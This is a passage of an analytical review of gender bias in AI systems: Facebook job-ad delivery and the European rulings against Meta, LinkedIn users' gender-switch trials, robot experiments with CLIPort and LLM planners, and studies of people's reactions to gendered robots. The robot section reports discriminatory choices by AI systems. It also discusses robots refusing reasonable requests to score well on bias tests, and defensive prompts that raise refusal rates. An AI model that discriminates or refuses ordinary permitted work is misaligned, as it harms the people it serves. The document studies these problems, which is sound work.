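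The 12.4% figure may partly reflect random variation, because two identical profiles of the same gender might also receive slightly different lists, and the study had no such pairs for comparison. Random variation can't easily explain the consistent differences in pay and wording, though. The small pay gap also doesn't rule out steering between occupations, which the study couldn't detect because every profile asked for a specific one. A board that showed more office jobs to undecided women and more engineering jobs to undecided men could still produce the same small gap.

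### From test ads to two rulings

Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, ran job ads on Facebook without targeting either gender. It reports that in its British test, women made up 95% of the people shown an ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those shown one for psychologists, while men made up 75% of those shown one for pilots. Arab News' *Facebook slammed over sexist job advertising* reports that men made up 96% of those shown the ad for mechanics. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in", according to IZA World of Labor's *Facebook gets accused of failing to prevent sexist job advertising*.

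The group found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to CNN. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that in the 2022 and 2023 tests, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by men, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by women.

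These tests were simpler than Imana and colleagues' and did not compare jobs with similar requirements. A 96% male audience may also be close to men's share of the car repair workforce, but using that share as the baseline would justify hiding ads for mechanics' jobs from women because few women are mechanics.

Global Witness and women's rights groups took the findings to human rights and data protection authorities in France and the Netherlands. An earlier complaint to two British regulators was still open at the time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

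European law gave the groups an advantage over academic researchers. Training slides on AI and discrimination from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2026) list three relevant articles of the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment at work. Article 2 defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification, and Article 14 forbids it in access to employment. Under Article 19, once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. Global Witness therefore did not need to explain how the algorithm worked, which only Meta could do.

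On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of gender in how Facebook delivered job ads. As MediaLaws describes the reasoning, the delivery system was neutral on its face because it learned from what people clicked, but this could reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitored the results. The test ads were enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the institute concluded Meta had failed to rebut. Meta acknowledged that gender could be among the data the algorithm used, and it did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. According to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025), the institute found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, and told the company to revise it.

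France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, also found indirect discrimination on 10 October 2025. It recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. The groups behind the complaint said this appeared to be the first such decision by a European regulator, which seems inconsistent with the Dutch ruling eight months earlier.

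Meta's main public defence had been that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. That rule matters, but it doesn't resolve the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted by gender either, and the skew arose later, when Meta delivered the ads. A remedy can cover delivery too. MediaLaws reports that a US settlement over housing ads required Meta to develop a new system to address discrimination in how its algorithm delivers those ads.

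The French deadline passed in January 2026, and it is unclear what, if anything, Meta reported. Both rulings carry moral and evidential weight, but the Dutch institute's opinions are non-binding and the French watchdog made recommendations, so a complainant would have to go to court for an enforceable order. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that place targeted job ads as high-risk, so the delay to its duties for high-risk systems applies to them too.

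### Women who posted as men on LinkedIn

In November 2025, many women on LinkedIn changed their profiles to look male and reported that far more people saw their posts. The best-known case was Megan Cornish, a mental health professional. Within a week, LinkedIn was displaying her posts four times as often. Telford reports in the *Washington Post* article *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Cornish had also used ChatGPT to make her writing more "male coded". ChatGPT replaced words such as "communicator" with phrases about "driving ethical growth".

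Other reports from the following weeks describe similar results. The entrepreneur Jo Dalton's reach rose by 244% after she changed her pronouns. AFP found that one of its reporters gained thousands more impressions on her posts after switching her settings to male than in the week before. TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap* collected further cases, some with the opposite result.

| User | What the user changed | Reported result |
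|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Wording of profile and posts, to seem male | Impressions quadrupled |
| Jo Dalton | Pronouns; also posted about the trial | Reach rose 244% |
| Simone Bonnett | Gender, pronouns, name and photo | Impressions rose 300% |
| Rachel Maron | Gender setting, a week after removing pronouns | A repost got 30,717 impressions, up from under 150 |
| Cass Cooper, a Black woman | Profile, to seem a white man and then a Black man | Reach fell, most sharply as a Black man |
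| Frank Dias | Gender, to female | Engagement fell |

Telford also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found that some women and men saw no meaningful change.

None of these trials had a control group, and the rises could have several ordinary explanations. People are most likely to try something new after a bad week, and the next week is often better. If someone usually gets 1,000 impressions a week but got 400 in the week before the trial, a return to normal is a rise of 150%. Users with dramatic results are also more likely to post about them. Many of the posts were about the gender switch itself, which was a popular topic at the time.

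The entrepreneurs Jane Evans and Cindy Gallop avoided some of these problems in an earlier trial by having two women and two men publish the same post at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men had 9,400, yet the men's posts reached more people. Gallop's post reached about 800 people, under 1% of her followers. However, four accounts are too few to separate the effect of gender from other differences between them, such as how active their followers were.

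LinkedIn denied the accusation. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, said the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is, and that changing the gender on a profile does not affect search or the feed. LinkedIn said it had tested a number of the posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution. It also said competition for attention was growing, with 15% more posts than a year earlier.

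Women could still be at a disadvantage even if the denial is true. LinkedIn had recently added large language models to its post-ranking systems. If these models rank posts in brisk business language higher, and men write that way more often, women's posts will rank lower on average even though the systems don't use gender as an input. Readers' habits could have a similar effect, because a system that promotes the posts people click on will reproduce any preference they have for posts by men. Facebook's job ads show that such indirect effects are possible. Imana and colleagues found mostly null results for LinkedIn, but they tested its ads, not its feed.

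Indirect effects could explain Cornish's result, because she changed her wording, but they can't explain every report. If a woman changes only her gender setting and leaves her text, name, pronouns and photo alone, the language model's input and what her readers see stay the same. A real rise in that case would mean that LinkedIn's systems do use gender, despite the company's denial.

### A test that would settle it

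A convincing trial would separately vary the gender setting, the signs of gender that readers can see (name, pronouns and photo) and the style of the text. Volunteers would write ordinary professional posts in advance, none of them about gender or the trial. An editor would prepare a second version of each post, with the same content but in the style that users call "male coded". Each week, the researchers would randomly assign each volunteer a combination of the three variables, and they would publish every result.

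The random draw deals with bad weeks, popular topics and changes to the algorithm, because these would affect all the combinations equally on average. The comparison would then separate the explanations:

- If the gender setting alone changes reach, LinkedIn's denial is wrong.
- If only the visible signs matter, readers' reactions are the likeliest cause, although the ranking system could also be reading names or pronouns.
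- If only the style matters, the system or its readers favour a way of writing. Whether this disadvantages women depends on how much less often they write that way, which a separate count of ordinary posts could establish.

The number of volunteers depends on how much impressions vary anyway. Suppose an account's weekly impressions typically vary by a factor of about 2.7, which is a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20%, the trial would need roughly:

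16 × (1 / ln 1.2)² ≈ 480 account-weeks with the change, and as many without it

That is 120 volunteers for eight weeks, and the same weeks can be used for all three comparisons. If switching to male quadrupled reach for a typical woman, the same formula gives only about eight account-weeks on each side. A dozen friends could detect an effect that large in two weeks, provided they used coin flips to decide who switches and when.

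The effect of visible signs of gender, such as a name or photo, would be the hardest to measure cleanly because existing followers would notice the change. LinkedIn could check the gender setting much faster by scoring the same posts under each setting, and it could publish the differences. To look for indirect effects, it could compare women's and men's posts that drew similar responses from their first viewers, and report whether the system then showed both to equally large audiences.

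## Tests of robots that select people or act on them

A robot can choose which object to pick up, whom to help, and whether to stop for something in its path. Researchers have tested all three choices for gender bias in simulations, with text prompts or on stored photographs, but not on robots at work.

### From words to movement

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language use AI models in two main ways, according to *RoboView-Bias* (2025). In the first, a single network takes in the camera image and the instruction and outputs movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a network of this kind built on Google's Gemini model. In the second, a model plans the steps and conventional control software carries them out. SayCan, an early planning method, gives an LLM a fixed list of actions and scores each one:

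score = probability that the action suits the instruction × probability that the robot can do it

The robot then performs the action with the highest score.

Whether a robot selects people or acts on them, it has to connect words with what its camera sees. Several robots have used the vision-language model CLIP, which OpenAI trained on material from the internet. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers that are similar if the picture matches the phrase. A robot told to pack the yellow block can use this to find the block. But CLIP also scores how well any face matches the word "doctor", even if nothing in the picture shows what the person does for a living.

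### Faces on blocks

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments on how this affects a robot's actions. The researchers ran CLIPort, a published system that combines CLIP with a robot arm, in a simulator with two blocks on a table and an empty brown box. Each block had a passport-style photograph of one person on every side. The 597 people in the photographs all wore grey shirts and had stated their own race and sex.

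The robot received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box", and could make up to three moves, so it could pack both blocks, one or neither. Over 1.3 million trials, it packed men's blocks more often than women's in every racial group.

| Person pictured | Women's blocks packed | Men's blocks packed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44.5% | 49.0% | −4.5 points |
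| Asian | 43.5% | 49.1% | −5.6 points |
| Latina or Latino | 40.8% | 48.6% | −7.8 points |
| Black | 37.5% | 46.5% | −9.0 points |
| All | 41.6% | 48.8% | −7.2 points |

The often-quoted figure that the robot selected men 8% more comes from Georgia Tech's press release *Flawed AI Makes Robots Racist, Sexist* (2022). It matches the result for a single command, "pack the person block", after which the robot left 26.3% of the women's blocks and 18.3% of the men's in place. Over all commands, the gap was 7.2 percentage points, so the robot packed men's blocks about 17% more often than women's.

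Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference between groups as a "malignant stereotype". They found one in 27 of 28 comparisons, including a gap of only 0.6 points between Latino and Asian men. The trials used each face more than 4,000 times on average, so the results are very precise for these 597 people. They are less precise for women and men in general, especially since only 56 of the 597 were Latina women and 57 were Asian women.

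### Doctors, homemakers and janitors

The next table shows how often the robot packed each group's blocks as a percentage of the rate for white men under the same command.

| Person pictured | "Block" | "Person" | "Doctor" | "Homemaker" | "Janitor" | "Criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 96 | 79 | 84 | 92 | 72 | 89 |
| Asian women | 92 | 76 | 83 | 93 | 76 | 103 |
| Latina women | 87 | 73 | 80 | 97 | 66 | 81 |
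| Black women | 80 | 69 | 78 | 100 | 71 | 81 |
| Asian men | 104 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 95 | 94 |
| Latino men | 99 | 94 | 99 | 104 | 104 | 99 |
| Black men | 97 | 88 | 94 | 99 | 95 | 106 |

When told to pack the doctor, the robot was less likely to choose women than men. This is the best-known result, but the gap was larger for "person" and "janitor" in all four groups of women. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the system favours men in general, but not that it links men with medicine in particular. Compared with the plain command "pack the block", the word "doctor" significantly lowered the rate at which the robot chose white and Asian women, but not Black or Latina women.

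"Homemaker" did seem to trigger a specific association. It significantly raised the relative rate for Black women, from 80 to 100, and for Latina women, from 87 to 97. No group of women had a higher rate than white men, although the press release says the robot tended to identify women as homemakers over white men.

According to the press release, the robot identified Black men as criminals 10% more than white men, but the table shows a difference of 6%. The rate for Black men rose about 9 points when the wording changed from "block" to "criminal", but this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

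### Whether the robot should refuse

Hundt and colleagues argue that equal rates would not be enough. A photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so any choice repeats the discredited idea that appearance reveals character or status. In the press release, Hundt says that "a well-designed system would refuse to do anything" when told to pack the criminal. CLIPort met this standard in 33% of trials, because it packed nothing, but the standard counts any inaction as success, even that of a robot that is switched off.

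One objection is that the task forces a choice without offering a correct answer, so a wrong answer is unsurprising. CLIPort learned to move whichever object best fits a description, and it has no way to answer "none of these". The 33% are therefore probably failed attempts, not refusals.

The objection explains why the robot acted, but not why it favoured men, since a forced choice between two uninformative faces should favour neither gender. The objection is also a reason to redesign such systems, because a robot in a home or shop will sometimes receive commands that have no good answer.

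A stronger objection is that a robot can score well on this measure by refusing reasonable requests. If a child asks for the doctor doll and one doll wears a white coat and a stethoscope, the robot should hand it over. A fair test would count unnecessary refusals as well as failures to refuse. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* on SteerViT, a vision model that highlights the part of a picture a phrase refers to. Some phrases named roles visible in the picture, such as "the police officer", while others named absent objects or traits that nobody can see, such as "the criminal".

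SteerViT always has to highlight something, and its output separated the two kinds of phrase barely better than chance. Azizi and colleagues added an output that means "nothing here" and retrained part of the model. The retrained model refused 99.8% of the sensitive words it had seen in training and 62% of new ones, while still pointing at visible people or roles.

Current robot models rarely refuse tasks they should decline, unless they are prompted to. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 declined about 19% of such tasks, which included physically impossible and contradictory ones. Defensive instructions in the prompt raised this to 92%. The test did not concern gender, but it suggests that a robot maker could make a model refuse much more often without retraining it.

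Refusal would solve only part of the problem that Hundt and colleagues found. Every block in their experiment showed a person, so the robot could reasonably obey "pack the person block" by packing both blocks. Women fared worse under that command than under "doctor". Black women's blocks had a rate of only 80 even under "pack the block", which requires no judgement about people. In these cases the robot needs to recognise women as reliably as men.

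### Robots that plan with an LLM

Two years later, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested the planning step in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). They used the SayCan method with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and assumed that the robot could carry out every action equally well. In one prompt, the robot needed help with the laundry and could choose between a man and a woman. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each, then swapped the order of the two people and averaged the results.

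The table shows the man's probability minus the woman's, in percentage points. A positive figure means that the model favoured the man.

| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask to carry a heavy box | +32 | −14 |
| Ask to cook dinner | −11 | −12 |
| Ask to do the laundry | −42 | −13 |
| Ask to serve coffee at a meeting | +14 | −7 |
| Ask to take notes at a meeting | −14 | −5 |
| Help with luggage in a hotel | −43 | −14 |
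| Approach first in a museum | −25 | −1 |

GPT-3.5's answers mostly fit old stereotypes, with men carrying boxes and women doing laundry. The result for serving coffee is unclear, because the paper's text reports that GPT-3.5 favoured women but its figure shows that it favoured men. Mistral favoured women for every task, including carrying the heavy box, which looks more like a general lean towards the word "woman" than a stereotype.

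If a robot always takes the most probable option, a small difference in probability can decide every choice. If the woman has a 52.5% probability of being asked to take notes and the man 47.5%, the robot will ask the woman every time. The average can also hide an effect of word order. If Mistral gave the man 60% when the prompt named him first and 35% when it named him second, the average difference (man minus woman) would be (20 − 30) / 2 = −5 points, the same as in the table, but the robot would ask whoever was named first.

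Differences between cisgender people and others were often larger than those between women and men. In the hotel test, GPT-3.5 favoured cisgender people over transgender, non-binary and agender people by 78 points, while Mistral favoured the latter groups by 28. Mistral also assigned a probability of at least 50% to a trans woman being a "high" security risk.

Some results disadvantaged men. Mistral assigned a probability of more than 50% to "low" trust for "a man" as a co-worker, and both models tended to give cisgender men low priority for rescue.

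Each figure for women and men comes from one sentence tested in two orders, so a different wording might change it. Azeem and colleagues also put the person's gender in the prompt, whereas a real robot would have to learn it from a conversation or guess it from a camera image. Both models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than those developers now put in robots.

### Whether vehicles and robots see women

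A vehicle or mobile robot has to detect people before it can avoid them. Person detectors mark the people in a camera image, and the usual measure of failure is the miss rate, the share of people they fail to mark.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in a standard set of photographs by age and gender and tested 24 leading detectors. All 24 missed children more often than adults, a significant difference. The average difference between genders was not significant. Azeem and colleagues, including Brandão, later wrote that audits have shown detectors to be more likely to miss women, a stronger claim than Brandão's study supports.

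Later work also points to age more than gender. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight detectors on four datasets and reported a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) mentions gender as a concern, but its examples of known bias involve children and people with darker skin, and its own tests cover body position and people partly hidden from view.

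These studies can't rule out a small gender gap. If a detector misses 20% of men and 22% of women, a test would need roughly this many people of each gender to have an 80% chance of finding the difference:

16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02² = 6,400

A gap of that size would matter if it led to more collisions. A vehicle that misses a pedestrian in one photograph may still detect them, because it takes many pictures of the same person as it moves and often has other sensors.

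### Current robot models

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how a current robot model treats women and men. The tests that exist cover other risks. *Gemini Robotics* reports whether models recognise dangerous advice, such as telling an 82-year-old to balance on a chair, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports whether they stay within limits on how much a robot can lift. *RoboView-Bias* measures visual bias using scenes of solid shapes instead of people. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), a vision-language model decided which of two people should get a delivery first, but the unfairness the paper describes concerns how likely people were to complain.

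Azizi and colleagues come closest, although they tested vision models without a robot. They showed the models grids of two women and two men and asked them to pick "the person". An unbiased model would pick a woman half the time.

| Model | Chose a woman for "the person" |
|---|---|
| SteerViT | 15.4% |
| CLIPSeg | 29.1% |
| SAM 3 | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.8% |

On 3,096 ordinary photographs that included both women and men, SteerViT chose a woman 24.5% of the time, though women were 48.8% of the people pictured. The male default that Hundt and colleagues found in 2022 therefore persists in some recent models but not in others. SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL are not safe choices for a robot either, because both showed stronger gender stereotypes about occupations than SteerViT.

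### From simulation to real robots

Hundt and colleagues chose not to use a physical arm, partly for ethical reasons and partly because OpenAI's terms for CLIP advised against untested deployment. They point out that engineers who find a fault in a simulated aircraft or robot assume the real one has it too, until they fix it. This assumption is sensible when deciding whether to build something, but it doesn't measure how often a real robot would act on a stereotype.

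The simulation simplified several things that could change the result. The gripper could grasp any object perfectly, and the faces appeared without the clothes, tools and surroundings that normally accompany people. A stethoscope might help a robot identify a female doctor correctly, or a kitchen might lead it to label her a homemaker. The experiment also does not show how often anyone would tell a robot to pick out a doctor by face.

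Hundt and colleagues also describe a harm that does not require such a command. If a warehouse robot fails more often on packages that picture Black women, workers have to handle those packages by hand, and the products may cost more. The low rate for Black women under "pack the block" makes this plausible for a robot that finds products by their appearance. The harm would not arise in a warehouse that identifies products by barcode.

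## Experiments on how people respond to robots given a gender

The robots that Hundt and colleagues tested had learned associations about women and men from their training data. The experiments below examine bias in people, such as a designer who decides that a reception robot should have a woman's voice, or a user who assumes that a robot with short hair would be good at repairs, though the software is the same either way. Designers' choices can also perpetuate the bias. If they give female voices mostly to machines that serve, customers will hear a woman's voice taking orders many times a day.

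*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) divides robot gendering into two steps. Designers encode gender by adding cues, and users decode it by deciding whether the robot seems female or male. Users can also gender a robot without cues from designers, as some have done with the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner.

### Voice, name, hair and body shape

Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers from 2005 to 2021 in which researchers gave the same humanoid robot at least two genders. Most of the studies changed the voice, since people tend to hear a pitch of about 110 hertz as male and about 210 hertz as female. Nearly half used names, such as James and Mary. A few changed the face, clothes, colour, hair or body shape. One team drew a "female" robot with a narrow waist and with shoulders 80% as wide as the "male" robot's.

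Unlike a swap test, many of these experiments changed several cues at once, so they can't show which one mattered. Of the 28 studies that changed the voice, 19 also changed something else. Unusually, a 2015 study by Rea and colleagues changed only the pronoun and called the robot Taylor throughout. The pronoun alone changed which gender people saw in the robot.

Researchers also need to check that participants noticed the gender cue, but more than a third of the studies did not do this. Passing the check does not always mean that participants saw one robot as male and the other as female. In one study, the "male" robot averaged 5.50 and the "female" robot 6.07 on what was probably a seven-point scale from masculine to feminine. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages were on the feminine side.

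### Matching robots to jobs

The best-known experiment on robots' looks is by the psychologists Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel. According to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, they asked 30 male and 30 female students to look at pictures of two robot heads and consider possible uses for them. According to their summary, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Sexism affects robots* (2012), participants saw the short-haired robot as more "agentic" (assertive and independent) and the long-haired one as more "communal" (warm and caring). They also considered the short-haired robot better suited to stereotypically male tasks and the long-haired one to stereotypically female tasks.

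Pacific Standard concluded that long hair is enough to get a robot feminine work. The experiment can't show that, because Eyssel and Hegel also gave the long-haired robot more defined lips. Each participant also saw both robots, so the differences in hair and lips were easy to spot and strongly hinted at what interested the researchers.

Grassini and Guidi (2026) avoided the side-by-side comparison by showing each of 329 people one picture, of either a masculine or a feminine robot. They registered their hypotheses in advance. As in the earlier work, people rated the masculine robot as more suitable for stereotypically masculine tasks such as repairing a bike, performing surgery and guarding a home. Unlike in the earlier work, the robot's looks made no detectable difference for stereotypically feminine tasks such as caring for a child and preparing meals.

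A robot's job can also affect which gender people prefer. In *When stereotypes meet robots*, Tay, Jung and Park (2014) had 164 people meet a robot in a laboratory. It either took their temperature as a healthcare robot or asked for their help with an intruder as a security robot. The researchers gave it a male or female name (John or Joan) and voice, and an introverted or extroverted personality. They report that people preferred a female healthcare robot and a male security robot, but that matching the robot's personality to the job had a stronger effect. In an earlier experiment by Tay with 40 participants, people considered a security robot more useful and acceptable if its gender fitted the stereotype.

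The preference found in 2014 was limited. According to Perugia and Lisy's summary, the match improved people's feelings about using the robot and, for the healthcare robot, their sense of control. The robot's gender did not affect trust or acceptance.

### Null results and the review

Bryant, Borenstein and Howard (2020), in *Why Should We Gender?*, tested whether a robot's gender affects how competent people think it would be in various occupations. They showed 150 people a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with a male, female or neutral name and voice. The robot's gender had no detectable effect on how competent people thought it was or how much they trusted its competence. Neuteboom and de Graaf, in *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks*, had 89 people read descriptions of robots at work. Robots doing analytical tasks seemed more competent, but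 Perugia and Lisy report that the robot's gender had no significant effect.

Null results like these are common. The 35 papers in the review used 132 outcome measures, and the robot's gender alone significantly affected 22 of them, or 17%. If gender never mattered, about 7 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold (132 × 0.05 = 6.6), so some of the effects are probably real. But gender alone had no significant effect on any of the 33 measures of competence, likability and acceptance. Most of the clear effects were on stereotypes, such as how caring or assertive the robot seemed and which tasks suited it.

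Studies of the same behaviour have often produced different results. In 2009, Siegel and colleagues had a robot describe itself to 134 people and ask for a donation. Men gave more to the female version, while women showed no preference. Two later studies repeated the idea. One, with 36 participants, found that the female robot received more, and the other, with 64, found no difference.

It is also unclear whether people prefer a robot of their own gender. In the review, 16 measures showed a significant effect of the combination of robot and participant gender, with eight favouring a match and eight a mismatch. Children mostly responded better to a robot of their own gender, but the results for adults were inconclusive.

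### Small samples and pictures

Most of these studies were too small to rule out a modest effect. The papers in the review had about 111 participants each on average. If each person sees one robot and the outcome is a rating, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest difference = 4 × typical spread of the ratings / √(people per robot gender)

| Study | People per robot gender | Smallest difference, as a share of the spread |
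|---|---|---|
| Bryant and colleagues | 50 | 0.57 |
| Average paper in the review, with two robots | 56 | 0.54 |
| Tay and colleagues | 82 | 0.44 |
| Grassini and Guidi | 165 | 0.31 |

If ratings on a seven-point scale typically vary by 1.4 points, Bryant and colleagues would probably have missed a difference of less than 0.8 points. Their result counts against a large effect of gender on perceived competence, but a smaller one could still exist.

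Small samples also make positive results less reliable. A small study reaches statistical significance only if the measured difference is large, so small studies that report an effect tend to overestimate it.

Most of the evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to robots comes from the only three papers in the review that used still pictures. These papers are not fully independent, because Eyssel was an author of at least two of them. In Rea and colleagues' study, by contrast, 39 people chatted with a real robot about hobbies and work. They noticed its gender but did not apply stereotypes to it. Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel had 120 people solve tasks with a real robot in 2017 and found no stereotyping either.

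One likely reason is that a picture gives people little else to judge a robot by. Someone looking at a drawing of a head with long hair has to guess whether the robot would be helpful, which someone who has just worked with it already knows. First impressions could still matter outside the laboratory, because customers often choose a product from a photograph.

### AI managers and paid assistants

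Several recent experiments use AI systems without a physical body, which makes it easier to recruit large samples. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026), participants solved a puzzle in a group, and an "AI manager" then supposedly chose the best player for a 50p bonus, though the choice was random. The first experiment had 1,157 participants and described the manager only in text, as "she", "he" or "the manager".

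The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings, which included fairness, trust and leadership. Whether the manager had picked the participant mattered most. With about 386 people per gender, the study could probably have detected a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so it is stronger evidence against a gender effect than the null results on robots. It also did not reproduce the pattern in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), which, according to Han and colleagues, found that female AI managers could be judged more harshly after unfavourable decisions.

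Gender did matter in the second experiment, which used faces instead of text. Participants rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, mainly when the decision was favourable. This is the opposite of the stereotype that men are more competent. The faces may have differed in more than gender, though, because the researchers built them from people's mental images of managers. If the feminine faces also looked friendlier, that could explain the higher ratings.

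Behaviour can reveal biases that ratings miss. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given a gender. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying a partner who cooperates. According to LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), people tended to exploit partners labelled female and distrust those labelled male, whether human or AI. They exploited "female" AI even more than they exploited women.

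*AI Gender Bias* (Bhutia, 2026) describes a University of Limerick study, reported in October 2026, in which 189 people worked in a virtual-reality office with a text chatbot, a desk robot and human-like assistants that looked male or female. They then divided money between themselves and the assistants. The assistants used the same technology, but participants paid the male-looking one 10.25% more. InternetUA's *Науковці викрили віртуальний сексизм* (2026) adds that the money was real and that the two human-like assistants were called Johan and Johanna.

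The Euronews headline *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) slightly overstates the gap. If Johan gets 10.25% more than Johanna, she gets 9.3% less than he does (1 − 1/1.1025). The press reports leave out how much individual payments varied, so readers can't tell from them whether chance could explain the gap.

Even if the gap is real, gender may not be its direct cause. Participants also saw the male assistant as more human-like, and they paid human-like assistants more. Johan may have been the more convincing animation. A study with many male and female characters, matched for how human they look, could separate the two explanations. The participants' own account helps little, because they said that they did not care about the assistant's gender and preferred AI that was clearly not human, but they paid more to the male assistant and to assistants they saw as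 human-like.

### Errors, refusals and blame

People may forgive some robots' mistakes more readily than others'. To examine this, Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's argument that people hold one another responsible through feelings such as resentment and gratitude. Stedtler and Leventi object that these feelings also enforce social roles. People may resent a woman for failing to be accommodating, although she has done nothing wrong. They may likewise expect a robot that seems female to apologise and make up for its errors, and blame it more when it does not.

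Their paper makes a philosophical argument and reports no new experiment, but it draws on several existing ones. In one, male users preferred an apologetic voice assistant to have a female voice rather than a male one. In another, with 118 participants, men liked male robots but not female ones when the robots refused morally questionable commands.

In a third study, children rated a robot that showed anger or happiness. They liked the female robot's appearance less when it looked very angry. Stedtler and Leventi, like Perugia and Lisy, see this as a sign that people like female robots less when the robots are not compliant. But the children also liked the female robot less when it showed medium happiness than when it showed low happiness, which does not fit that explanation.

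The argument also holds only if how people treat female robots affects how they treat women. Stedtler and Leventi cite evidence that behaviour towards robots can carry over to people, but Perugia and Lisy list the effect of robot stereotypes on attitudes to humans as a gap in the research. Researchers could test this directly by having a male or female robot make the same mistake, recording how much participants blame it, and then asking them to judge a colleague's mistake. If those who met the female robot judged women more harshly than those who met the male one did, the concern would be justified.

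### Assistants that receive abuse

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, raised a similar concern about voice assistants in its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title is a reply that Apple's assistant Siri used to give to sexist insults. UNESCO objected that companies gave assistants female voices by default and had them respond politely or flirtatiously to abuse. It warned that this could teach users that women are there to serve and will tolerate insults. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage gendered insults.

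The legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa has renewed the objection. InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* quotes her warning that female defaults risk "normalising gendered subordination". She also cites a study there in which up to 50% of exchanges between people and machines were abusive. That figure is a maximum, and it does not show that the female voice causes the abuse. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same assistant with a female and a male voice.

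In a 2021 study, Katie Winkle and colleagues showed schoolchildren a female robot that encouraged girls to study robotics and then faced a sexist insult. Girls found the robot more credible when it argued back, and the researchers reported less gender bias among boys. This suggests that a female robot need not reinforce the stereotype of the obliging woman. However, the children watched a staged exchange, so the study does not show whether arguing back would stop an abusive user. Perugia and Lisy consider a firm response like this a better model than the joking replies that assistants originally gave.

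### Forced choices and robots with a race

Researchers also disagree about whether people see robots as having a race, and the disagreement shows how an experiment's answer options can create an effect. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes a March 2026 study in which He, Zhang and Barfield asked more than 1,000 Americans to choose a robot for a building site, a hospital, a tutoring session and a sports field. The six robots differed only in colour. Four had human skin tones, one was silver and one was teal. Participants who picked a robot with a human skin tone tended to follow racial stereotypes, for example by choosing one with a Black skin tone for sport.

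But people chose silver or teal roughly half the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Many evidently avoided the skin tones when they could. Without those two options, they would have had to make a choice that looked racial.

Suppose 100 people must choose a dark or a light robot for building work. Twenty hold the stereotype and choose the dark one, and the other 80 have no preference and split evenly. In total, 60 people choose the dark robot and 40 the light one, and the study reports that most people chose in line with the stereotype. If people could also answer "no preference", 20 would choose the dark robot and 80 would choose that option.

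Participants who have no preference but are forced to choose may not split evenly, because colour is the only thing that distinguishes the robots. Some participants said they chose dark robots for construction because dirt would show less. The researchers treat such practical reasons as a way of hiding bias, though some participants may have meant them. Concern about dirt can't explain why the choices of robot for tutoring also followed a stereotype, so the forced choice is unlikely to explain all of the results.

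Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that people playing a shooting game treated dark and light robots much as they treated Black and white people. The bias disappeared when the researchers added a brown robot. A 2022 study by Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban found that skin tone and male or female traits had at most "scant influence" on how people stereotyped a humanoid robot. Participants seemed to judge it mainly as a robot.

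Most gender experiments share the weakness of offering only male and female robots, as 89% of the studies in Perugia and Lisy's review did. Even asking people how masculine or feminine a robot is can prompt them to assign it a gender they had not thought about. Perugia and Lisy suggest less direct questions. One team, for example, asked people to name a robot and let them choose a technical name instead of a human one.

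### The case for gender-neutral design

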